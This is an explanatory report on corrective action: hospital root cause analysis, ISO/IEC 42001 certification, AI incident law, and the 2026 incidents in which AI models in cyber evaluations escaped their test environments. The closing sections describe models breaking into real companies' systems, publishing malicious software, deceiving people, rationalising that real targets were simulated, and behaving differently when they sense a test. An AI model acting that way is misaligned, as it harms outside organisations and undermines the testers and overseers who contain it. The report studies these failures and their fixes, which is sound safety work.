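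*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017) is the study that comes closest to measuring recurrence. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues reviewed 302 investigations from 2001 to 2008 at one large teaching hospital in New York State. Only 106 led to proposed solutions. The most common proposals were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%).

Surgeons at the hospital kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, despite an investigation each time. After one such case, the investigating team wrote that the policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. The team did not explain why the count had failed, so staff could learn nothing new from the meetings.

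Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events recurred because the remedies were weak. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group, and a hospital that performs 35,000 operations a year would probably leave sponges in some patients even with good remedies. They also could not review each solution in its context. The same events might have recurred if the hospital had agreed on excellent remedies but never carried them out.

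Some evidence also supports weak remedies. *Systems Thinking in Mental Health Patient Safety*, a review of research, cites before-and-after analyses in which staff training and new policies were associated with lower suicide rates among patients. Other changes at the same time could have contributed, so these analyses don't prove that the training worked, but they do provide evidence about outcomes, which most studies that dismiss training as weak lack.

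### Why investigators choose weak remedies

A team that names a person's behaviour as the cause will naturally recommend changing that behaviour. In Hong Kong, 46% of the root causes concerned staff behaviour, and the most common single cause was failure to follow a policy or guideline. Many reports called this a "violation" even when the employee had merely forgotten a step, although safety specialists reserve that term for deliberate departures from a rule. In one case involving a wrong antibiotic dose, the team blamed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist without describing what had been unclear. It recommended telling staff about the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

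Kwok and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of expertise. The hospital authority had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009, and most team members had no formal training in it. This can't be the whole explanation, because England's professional investigators also made mostly weak recommendations. Those investigators favour a systems approach, but staff interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* said that it tended to neglect human error. They also said that root cause analysis often overlooked problems in the system.

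The English investigators gave a more direct explanation in focus groups. They discussed draft recommendations with the national organisations that would have to act on them, and sometimes weakened the drafts. One investigator said they had "had to soften" a proposal because the recipients had called it unachievable. Another said that a lack of money or political will sometimes made the right remedy impossible.

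One recipient complained that the investigators had not measured the scale of the problem or the cost of solving it, and another was "drowning" in recommendations from many bodies. An official choosing between hundreds of recommendations, few of which include a cost, might reasonably pick those already in the organisation's plans.

Peerally and colleagues note that it may be appropriate for national recommendations to address policy and training, which hospitals could then turn into stronger measures. A national body can't move a ward's medicine cupboard, so its 92% isn't directly comparable with the hospital figures. The interviews are still direct evidence that investigators sometimes know of a stronger remedy and don't recommend it.

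Other explanations have less direct support. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that local teams that lack time and independence from the hospital may stop investigating once they find a cause that suits everyone. They also note that some causes are outside the hospital's control. If two drugs come in nearly identical boxes, the hospital can quickly warn its nurses, but only the manufacturer can change the box.

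Deadlines probably make this worse. The New York hospital completed its investigations within 30 to 60 days of the incident, and Hong Kong's hospitals had eight weeks to submit a report. A hospital can arrange a training session in that time, but rebuilding an operating theatre may take years. I expect longer deadlines to lead to stronger remedies, but none of these studies compared long deadlines with short ones.

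### When an incident has several causes

Most incidents happen only when several things go wrong together, but the name "root cause analysis" suggests that there is one cause to find. *The problem with root cause analysis* criticises this idea and the techniques that encourage it, such as the five whys, which lead investigators along a single chain of events.

The paper describes a real case from a large hospital. During a cataract operation, a surgeon replaces the patient's cloudy lens with an artificial one chosen for that patient. In this case, the surgeon brought the correct lens into the room and an assistant brought a wrong one. Staff failed to double-check, and the patient received the wrong lens. The hospital noticed quickly and repeated the operation safely.

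The investigators identified both the extra lens and the failed check as causes. The action plan included a training programme, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a new protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for choosing the lens. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

Which cause a hospital fixes can matter more than how thoroughly the hospital fixes it. Suppose a wrong lens is in the room in 1 operation out of 100, and the double check fails to catch it 1 time in 50. If the two are independent, the patient gets the wrong lens in 1 operation out of 5,000.

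| Remedy | Wrong lens in the room | Check fails | Patient gets the wrong lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Training that halves failed checks | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Keeping other lenses out of the room, with 95% success | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 |

At 5,000 operations a year, the training would cut the expected number of errors from one a year to one every two years, but there would still be about a 39% chance of another error in the following year. A single recurrence proves that the hospital's protocol and posters did not remove the cause, but they may still have made errors less frequent.

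Keeping other lenses out of the room would prevent far more errors in this example, but it might not have prevented the second real error. If that surgeon had chosen the wrong lens before the operation, it could have been the only one in the room. The hospital would then also need a way to check that the lens matches the patient's measurements.

### What firms learn after blaming human error

Blaming human error may draw attention away from other risks. *Driven to Distraction* (Park, 2023) tested this with accident reports that US natural gas pipeline operators filed from 2002 to 2012. After operators attributed failures to human error, they had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. They also learned less from failures with other causes.

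Park's explanation is that an organisation can pay attention to only so many things at once. People find human error striking, so a firm busy retraining its crews may neglect, say, corroding pipes. An effectiveness check could easily miss this. If an operator's failures from human error fall from 10 to 6 while those from other causes rise from 10 to 13, a check that counts only human error will show a 40% improvement, even though total failures have fallen only from 20 to 19.

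This study tested the idea more directly than the hospital reviews did, because it followed what happened after the failures. But the operators wrote the reports themselves. A firm that has just retrained everyone may be reluctant to blame human error again and record the next accident as an equipment failure. The numbers would then change in the same way even if nothing had changed in the field. Park's simulations, supplementary study and text analysis of the reports point to attention as the mechanism, though some relabelling is hard to rule out.

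Anand and Mukherjee, by contrast, found that drug and device makers learned less from slip-ups than from design faults. The two results may be compatible because the studies used different categories and measures. A process-related recall can result from a badly set machine as well as a careless operator, and one study measured recalls while the other measured pipeline accidents. Neither study supports the assumption that a firm is safer overall once it has dealt with the person at fault.

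### Checking whether the remedy worked

Organisations often check only that they carried out a remedy. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Resolution of Safety Deficiencies* (2003) was meant to determine whether the department had corrected known safety problems. The auditors checked whether staff had carried out the planned actions on schedule, but not whether those actions had fixed the problems.

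Organisations don't always carry out the corrective actions they plan. *The problem with root cause analysis* cites estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of theirs, so auditing completion does catch a common failure. An auditor can also confirm in minutes that a training session took place.

ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from a US association of hospital risk managers, recommends that hospitals hold a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the last investigation meeting, look at data on whether the corrective actions worked, review recurrent events and design new actions if necessary. Hospitals should also confirm that staff have followed the plan for 12 to 18 months. This last check would reveal whether staff had abandoned a remedy, but not whether the remedy was effective.

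Managers' opinions are also weak evidence that an action worked. In one study that Lea and colleagues reviewed, local managers rated 277 completed actions. They judged that 84% had made things better or much better and that none had made things worse. But managers have a reason to be generous about changes in their own departments. A count of later incidents would have been more convincing, though still incomplete, because hospital reporting systems record only a minority of incidents.

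### When a document is the right remedy

Changing a document can be part of changing the work, though critics of paperwork sometimes write as if the two were alternatives. People on different shifts or in different departments often need a document to coordinate at all. Records also make later inspection possible, as with the first mould finding that Pharmaceutics International had on file.

Ted Baker, who chairs England's national patient safety investigation body, argues in *Culture follows structure* (2026) that structural change must come before cultural change. On this view, telling staff to care more about safety achieves little until the organisation has given them set duties, routines and data. This is a reasonable argument, though a hospital can have all of these structures and ignore them.

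Strong remedies also depend on written procedures. In the invented bottling plant example, the refit procedure did not mention the maintenance schedule, so nobody maintained the valve that engineers had added. Retraining engineers on that procedure would not have helped, but rewriting it to mention the schedule would remove that cause for future refits, provided that engineers keep following it.

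A useful test is whether the failure could still have happened if everyone had followed the existing procedure. At the bottling plant it could have, so the procedure needed rewriting. In the first cataract operation, staff did not make a double check that was already required. The new protocol stressed the surgeon's responsibility, but the hospital still relied on someone to notice the wrong lens.

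A written rule could have protected the cataract patients better if it had changed the conditions in the room, for example by telling staff to keep all other lenses outside. Such a rule would probably still be graded as weak because it is a new procedure. The grade depends on the form of a remedy, so it may not reflect what the remedy would change.

Kellogg and colleagues describe a case where a new document may have been the right remedy. A patient in surgical intensive care stopped breathing on the way to an MRI scan. The hospital then developed a written algorithm for deciding whether such patients were stable enough to leave the unit for a non-urgent test. If doctors had previously lacked an agreed way to decide this, the algorithm would have given them one, but if they already had clear criteria and moved the patient because the scanner was free, it would have changed very little. The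 hospital could find out whether the algorithm helped by comparing how many patients deteriorated during transfers before and after the change, and by checking how often doctors overrode it.

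## What an AI management-system certificate examines

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI work, in December 2023. To certify a company against it, an auditor examines the company's policies, risk assessments, controls and records. The standard sets no passing score for a model and no limit on how often a model may misbehave. A certificate is therefore evidence about how a developer manages its work, and only indirectly about whether any particular model is safe.

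### What the standard leaves to the company

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reprints unchanged. They cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Other ISO management standards have the same clause numbers and much of the same wording, so a firm with a quality or information-security certificate already has part of what it needs.

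Some of the duties are specific to AI. A company must assess how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals and society, so a developer that had never considered misuse would fail an honest audit. The company must repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes.

The company decides what its management system covers, what it is trying to achieve, and how much risk is acceptable. Its management then approves any remaining risk. Two developers could find the same chance of their agents leaking customer data, and one could accept it while the other spent a year reducing it. Both could be certified if they followed their own procedures.

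An annex to the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems. None is automatically compulsory. The company decides which controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with the annex, and writes a statement of applicability that justifies including or excluding each control. Google Cloud tells customers on its page *ISO/IEC 42001* that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

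Twenty-five of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something. The testing control requires it to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system and what criteria it will use, but does not specify any test or passing score. A few controls would help an investigator after an incident. They call for event logs (at least while a system is in use), a way for outsiders to report harm, and a plan for telling users about incidents.

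### What clause 10.2 requires after a failure

The standard's version of CAPA is clause 10.2. It applies when there is a nonconformity, defined as the "non-fulfilment of a requirement". An AI incident is not always a nonconformity.

Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent read claims, and the agent deletes a customer's file. If the insurer's policy barred giving the agent permission to delete files, someone broke the policy and clause 10.2 applies. If the insurer had considered the risk, accepted it and written no such policy, it could argue that it had met every requirement.

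An auditor could reply that the standard's definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied", and few customers expect an insurer to delete their files. Another clause requires the company to consider corrective action when its controls do not achieve their intended results. An auditor therefore has good grounds to treat the deletion as a nonconformity, though a lenient one could still decide otherwise.

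Once clause 10.2 applies, its steps are similar to those at the invented bottling plant. The table applies them to the insurer. The third column lists evidence that would probably satisfy an auditor who works from documents, and the last column lists evidence that would show more about whether the fault is gone.

| Step | What clause 10.2 requires | Evidence that might pass an audit | Stronger evidence |
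|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Control and correct the nonconformity and deal with the consequences | A ticket recording that staff stopped the agent and restored the file | System logs confirming that every copy of the agent stopped |
| Cause | Determine the causes | A completed root cause form | A test in which the deletion happens only when the suspected cause is present |
| Similar cases | Determine whether similar nonconformities exist or could occur | Minutes of a meeting about other agents | A search of every agent's permissions |
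| Corrective action | Implement any action needed | An approved change request | A failed attempt to delete a test file from the agent's account |
| Effectiveness check | Review the effectiveness of the action | A manager's signature a month later | The rate of attempted deletions before and after, over enough tasks to detect a change |
| Wider changes | Change the management system if necessary | A revised procedure | New agents that start without the permission |

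Clause 10.2 requires more than the binding US drug rule does, and the company must also keep evidence of the results. But the clause does not set a deadline, require anyone independent to approve the plan, or specify how long to wait before the review.

The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out planned activities and achieves planned results. If the insurer planned only to retrain its engineers, it could count full attendance as the planned result and close the case, so a good auditor would ask what the training was supposed to prevent.

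Unlike the old US device rule, Clause 10.2 also does not require a company to check whether a fix caused a new fault. A separate clause on operations partly fills this gap by requiring the company to review the consequences of unintended changes. Side effects are a particular concern when the fix is to retrain a model, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* describes consistent performance after retraining as an open challenge that no widely adopted standard fully addresses. An auditor checking whether retraining worked must therefore rely largely on tests that the developer chose.

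### How auditors check

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for auditing management systems, and, since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, an additional standard for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks certifiers against both. Its checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), sets out the rules clause by clause.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors review the design of the management system and assess whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they check whether the company has put the system into practice and follows its own policies. Shorter surveillance audits follow in each of the next two years, and a recertification audit in the third. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but each must review what the company did about the nonconformities found in the previous audit.

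Auditors interview staff, watch work and read records, all on a sample basis. They agree the dates with the company in advance, and the company can object to individual auditors. The rules allow short-notice or unannounced audits, for example to investigate a complaint, but the certifier must tell its clients in advance under what conditions it would conduct one.

When auditors find a nonconformity, the company must analyse the cause and describe its fix. The auditors are not allowed to suggest a cause or a fix, which keeps them from later assessing their own advice. They must still decide whether the company's explanation is acceptable. If the insurer blames an engineer for the deletion, the auditor can reject the explanation but cannot tell the insurer to look at the agent's permissions.

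Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify the corrective action for every major nonconformity, but for a minor one it only has to accept a plan. A company can therefore get its certificate before it has fixed known minor faults. The certifier must eventually verify that corrective actions worked, but a note to the rule lets it do this by reviewing documents from the company, with a site visit "where necessary".

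An auditor who reads only documents can confirm that the insurer removed a permission, but would have trouble judging whether a developer had trained a model to stop deceiving its monitors. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore adds requirements for auditors, including at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, one year related to AI systems and 24 hours of audit training (ISO, 2025). The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the relevant part of the management system, which is the most important skill for corrective action.

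One year is a low requirement for auditing a frontier developer, although certifiers can bring in technical experts. The rule for team leaders is also lenient until the end of 2027, because experience of three information-security audits can replace experience of three AI management-system audits. This was probably unavoidable for a new standard, since someone has to lead the first audits.

The client can withhold material too. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether any records, source code or raw data are too sensitive to show. If it decides that it can't do an adequate audit without them, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. The certifier therefore has the authority to insist on access, but the client pays the certifier, as factories paid their pollution auditors in Gujarat before the reform.

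ISO/IEC 42006 restricts some conflicts of interest by barring certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, carrying out their internal audits or outsourcing the certification audit. The British certifier BSI offers training and a pre-certification assessment alongside certification, according to its sales page, *ISO/IEC 42001*. The rules permit this if the training is generic and the assessment only establishes the scope and the client's readiness.

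### What certifiers say they are certifying

DNV, a large Norwegian certifier, says in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* that an audit "verifies how your system is performing". DNV means the management system, but a customer could easily think it means the AI. DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* goes further and says that one of the standard's main objectives is to demonstrate that an organisation's AI systems are trustworthy.

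The standard itself makes the weaker claim that an organisation conforming to it "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" in its role with AI systems. According to a note to the definition of a control, controls may not always have their intended effect. BSI stays closer to the text by describing certification as an independent assessment of the management system. It also promotes certificates as something to present in tenders.

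EY CertifyPoint (2026), which certified Google's cloud business to the quality standard ISO 9001, printed on the certificate that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. One reason EY gives is the limits of sample-based assessment, which apply equally to ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate for an AI management system must carry a notice that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. The general auditing rules state that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

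### Which AI developers hold certificates

The companies' public pages mostly describe coverage by product. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate covering its services Q Business, Textract, Transcribe and Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google's certification that December. Google Cloud now lists its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app as covered.

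In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate from Schellman, an accredited American certifier. The announcement does not define the boundaries of "our AI management system" and directs readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its developer interface. That page sends users of consumer products to another page, which suggests a commercial scope but does not establish one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) does not give a scope either.

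OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows the privacy and security audit status of eight enterprise products, including its developer platform and its Codex coding assistant. The page does not include ISO/IEC 42001, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI has no such certificate, because the page may not list everything the company holds.

None of these pages lists model research or internal evaluation as part of the certified scope. This omission matters because several of the AI incidents of 2026 began in internal evaluations. A product scope may still cover some of that work. Under ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers are to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the annex has controls on design and testing. An auditor examining the Gemini app could reasonably ask how Google tested the model behind it, but would have less reason to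 ask about an experimental agent that no customer will use.

According to AIQI Consortium, a company may certify a single department, and a new organisation may qualify before it is fully operational if it can show evidence of its procedures. A new organisation would have few incidents to investigate, so its certificate could be almost no evidence of how well it fixes causes. A customer who wants to know what a certificate covers should ask for the exact scope wording and the statement of applicability, whose version number appears on the certificate.

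The certifiers issued all three announced certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 set special rules for AI auditors. AWS had a surveillance audit in November 2025 that ended with no findings. This is mildly reassuring about the areas the auditors sampled, but it also means the audit produced no new nonconformity whose repair a customer could ask about.

### European law on correcting AI systems

The closest legal equivalent to CAPA is in the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system with written procedures for testing, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately take corrective action, which can mean bringing the system into line, withdrawing, disabling or recalling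 it. Most of these remedies are corrections and may not remove the cause. But if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes.

Article 73 gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident to a national market surveillance authority. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but until it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. The rule is sensible for AI because a developer that hurriedly retrains a model might destroy the best evidence of why it failed. Neither Article 20 nor Article 73 explicitly requires the provider to check later whether the corrective action worked.

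The Act originally scheduled the high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself satisfy Article 17. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies only if the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard without modification in March 2026, according to the edition listed under ISO (2023), but the Commission's publication of the reference is a separate step.

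Another difference, which AIQI Consortium notes, is that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation's practices, while the Act concerns individual AI systems. DNV concedes that the Act has "a marked product focus". A company may choose its own level of acceptable risk under the standard, but the law cannot leave that choice entirely to the company. European standards bodies have therefore drafted a separate quality-management standard for Article 17, prEN 18286, and released it for public comment in October 2025.

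Developers of the largest general-purpose models have different duties, which have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires them to track serious incidents and possible corrective measures and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. The deadline is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. Developers who follow the code must also provide a root cause analysis that covers the outputs and inputs involved and any safeguards that failed. Their final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

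### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not have to include a cause or a corrective action.

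The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore fall outside the law. Large developers must still publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

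New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

### Who can inspect and who only receives reports

| Body | Role after an incident | Access to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU national market surveillance authorities | Receive reports on high-risk systems and can order corrective action | Documents, premises and, under stricter conditions, source code |
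| European Commission, through its AI Office | Receives reports on the largest general-purpose models and can require corrective measures | Documents and the model itself |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports | No inspection power under the frontier AI law |
| New York's new office, from 2027 | Receives reports and oversees developers' disclosures | Mainly what developers file |
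| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Reviews corrective action at the next audit, or sooner after a complaint | Whatever the contract and the client allow |

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

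For corrective action, direct access to the model is the most useful of these powers. After a developer reports a fix, a regulator with that access could repeat the conditions of the incident and see whether the behaviour returns. FDA investigators have to wait for the next bad batch or look for signs of one in the firm's records. But the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not give the Commission a routine right to enter sites, as the FDA has, so the Commission could have more trouble finding an incident that the developer never recorded.

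The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that an agent in an internal evaluation is exempt, and the Commission could reply that an agent acting on the public internet is being tested in real-world conditions.

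## AI incidents of 2026: stated causes, fixes and recurrence

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated cybersecurity test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its models had also broken into real systems. Over the next three months, both companies published reports on unauthorised actions by their models. These reports are the closest equivalent in AI to the FDA's warning letters, except that the company responsible for the failure writes them and decides what to include.

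### Anthropic's first explanation

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a mock system and retrieve hidden data. The models run without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because those would distort the results. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the real internet from a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

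In the incident that Anthropic then considered the most serious, the model Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

The first cause Anthropic gave was a misconfigured environment. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, so the instructions told the models they had none when they did. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what its developer intends.) Anthropic also listed precautions that either company could have taken, such as checking every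 route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests.

This was a reasonable first guess, because the three different models involved in the incidents shared the faulty environment. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, and promised more training. But the remedies it listed in July were mostly about infrastructure and vendors.

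### An incident the first explanation didn't fit

Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

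AISI had turned on internet access deliberately, so a mistaken connection could not be the cause. According to The Record, AISI said publicly that its own "evaluation design choices" had to some degree enabled the incident. But the design of the test doesn't explain why the models behaved so differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) later reported that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two.

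On these counts, unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and in 1 of the 79 runs with other models. All the models faced the same challenge, so something about Mythos 5 probably contributed. The comparison would be cleaner if every model had run with the same safeguards switched off, as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did.

AISI said it was adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests, and it searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also stopped enabling internet access by default. These are sensible changes to AISI's tests, but only Anthropic can retrain Mythos 5.

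### The August fixes

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed what the company had done so far. It said it had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It had built a monitor that detects when a model tries to get out of a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. It had also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and, for several weeks, paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

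It asked outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards to commit to new practices:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- The partner confirms that the challenge has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task will often look for a way around it.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and phrases limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction even if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
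- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends the run if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

The pauses only contained the problem, but the other measures are corrective actions because they change the conditions of later tests. They would also rank high on the scale that hospital researchers use, since a sealed environment works whether or not the model behaves well. Anthropic extended some of these measures to its own evaluations and training, although none of the three incidents happened there.

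Similar measures earlier in the year had missed some problems. In April, before anyone knew of the incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It separately froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and reinstated those only once they were fixed. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company wrote in August, above all those that outside partners ran. Some faulty training environments also stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false positives, much as laboratories in several drug plants had dismissed failed tests.

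By then Anthropic had also changed its explanation. It still blamed operational security, but added two problems with the models, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Why Anthropic revised the cause

In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic renamed the first problem biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. It called the second recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. In July, the company had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It wrote in September that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

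The best evidence for the revision came from experiments in which researchers edited the information available to a model and restarted it partway through an incident. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Such evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

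Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers restarted it without changes, it acted against the target about 69% of the time, compared with 67% when they added evidence that the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases Opus 4.7 read without changing anything. When the user's instructions said that access was prohibited, it left the target alone every time.

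This is much better evidence about causes than a completed root cause form, because the researchers changed one suspected cause at a time and watched the result. It also supports Anthropic's advice to phrase limits as instructions, at least for Opus 4.7.

The experiments also undermined one of July's more hopeful findings. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When researchers re-ran that model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was mostly luck.

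Anthropic also searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Its most specific lead involves two versions of Mythos 5. Training for one version included some early tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model for accepting failure. Anthropic released the version trained without these tasks, which scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and which employees found much more usable.

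Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake and thinks the omission probably made Mythos 5 less aligned. Unlike the other version, the released one was also trained with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Such a penalty might make a model less inclined to check whether a target is in scope, though Anthropic doesn't propose this explanation.

As with the worn gasket in the invented bottling plant, each cause traces back to an earlier decision. The models could reach real systems because nobody had verified that the environment was sealed. Mythos 5 attacked those systems because it explained away the signs that they were real. Anthropic's training may have made it prone to this, and Anthropic chose that training partly because its tests had not shown how much worse the result might be.

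Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, which makes the open connection a root cause. The AISI incident is a good reason to treat the model's behaviour as a root cause too, because isolation can't protect anyone when the tester opens the connection on purpose.

### Re-running the failure

To test newer models, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that a model could solve only by going outside the stated scope. An automated AI auditor simulated the surrounding world. Researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, did so in 33% and 31% of runs.

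| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Part in the four real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | An early version broke into a third party's systems |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | Broke into a company's database |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | Published malicious software |
| Opus 5 | 31% | None |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | None |

The fall from 82% is far too large to be due to chance. If each model had 150 runs, the margin of error for the lower figures is about 7 or 8 percentage points. But Opus 4.7 scored 22% in the simulation and had still attacked a real company, so a score of around 30% is not very reassuring.

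We also can't tell from the improvement whether the August fixes worked. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents. It attributes the lower rates to changes it had made to training for other reasons, including better training environments. The models had therefore improved before Anthropic identified the fault.

Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often real users create such conditions. The hardest problem is that the models did severe harm only when they thought, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors. The test would overstate the danger of a model that is reckless only in simulations, and understate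 the danger of one that recognises tests and behaves well in them.

The results also depend on which behaviour researchers count. In a separate set of simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. But Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so a customer who saw only the coding result might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had solved the problem in that model.

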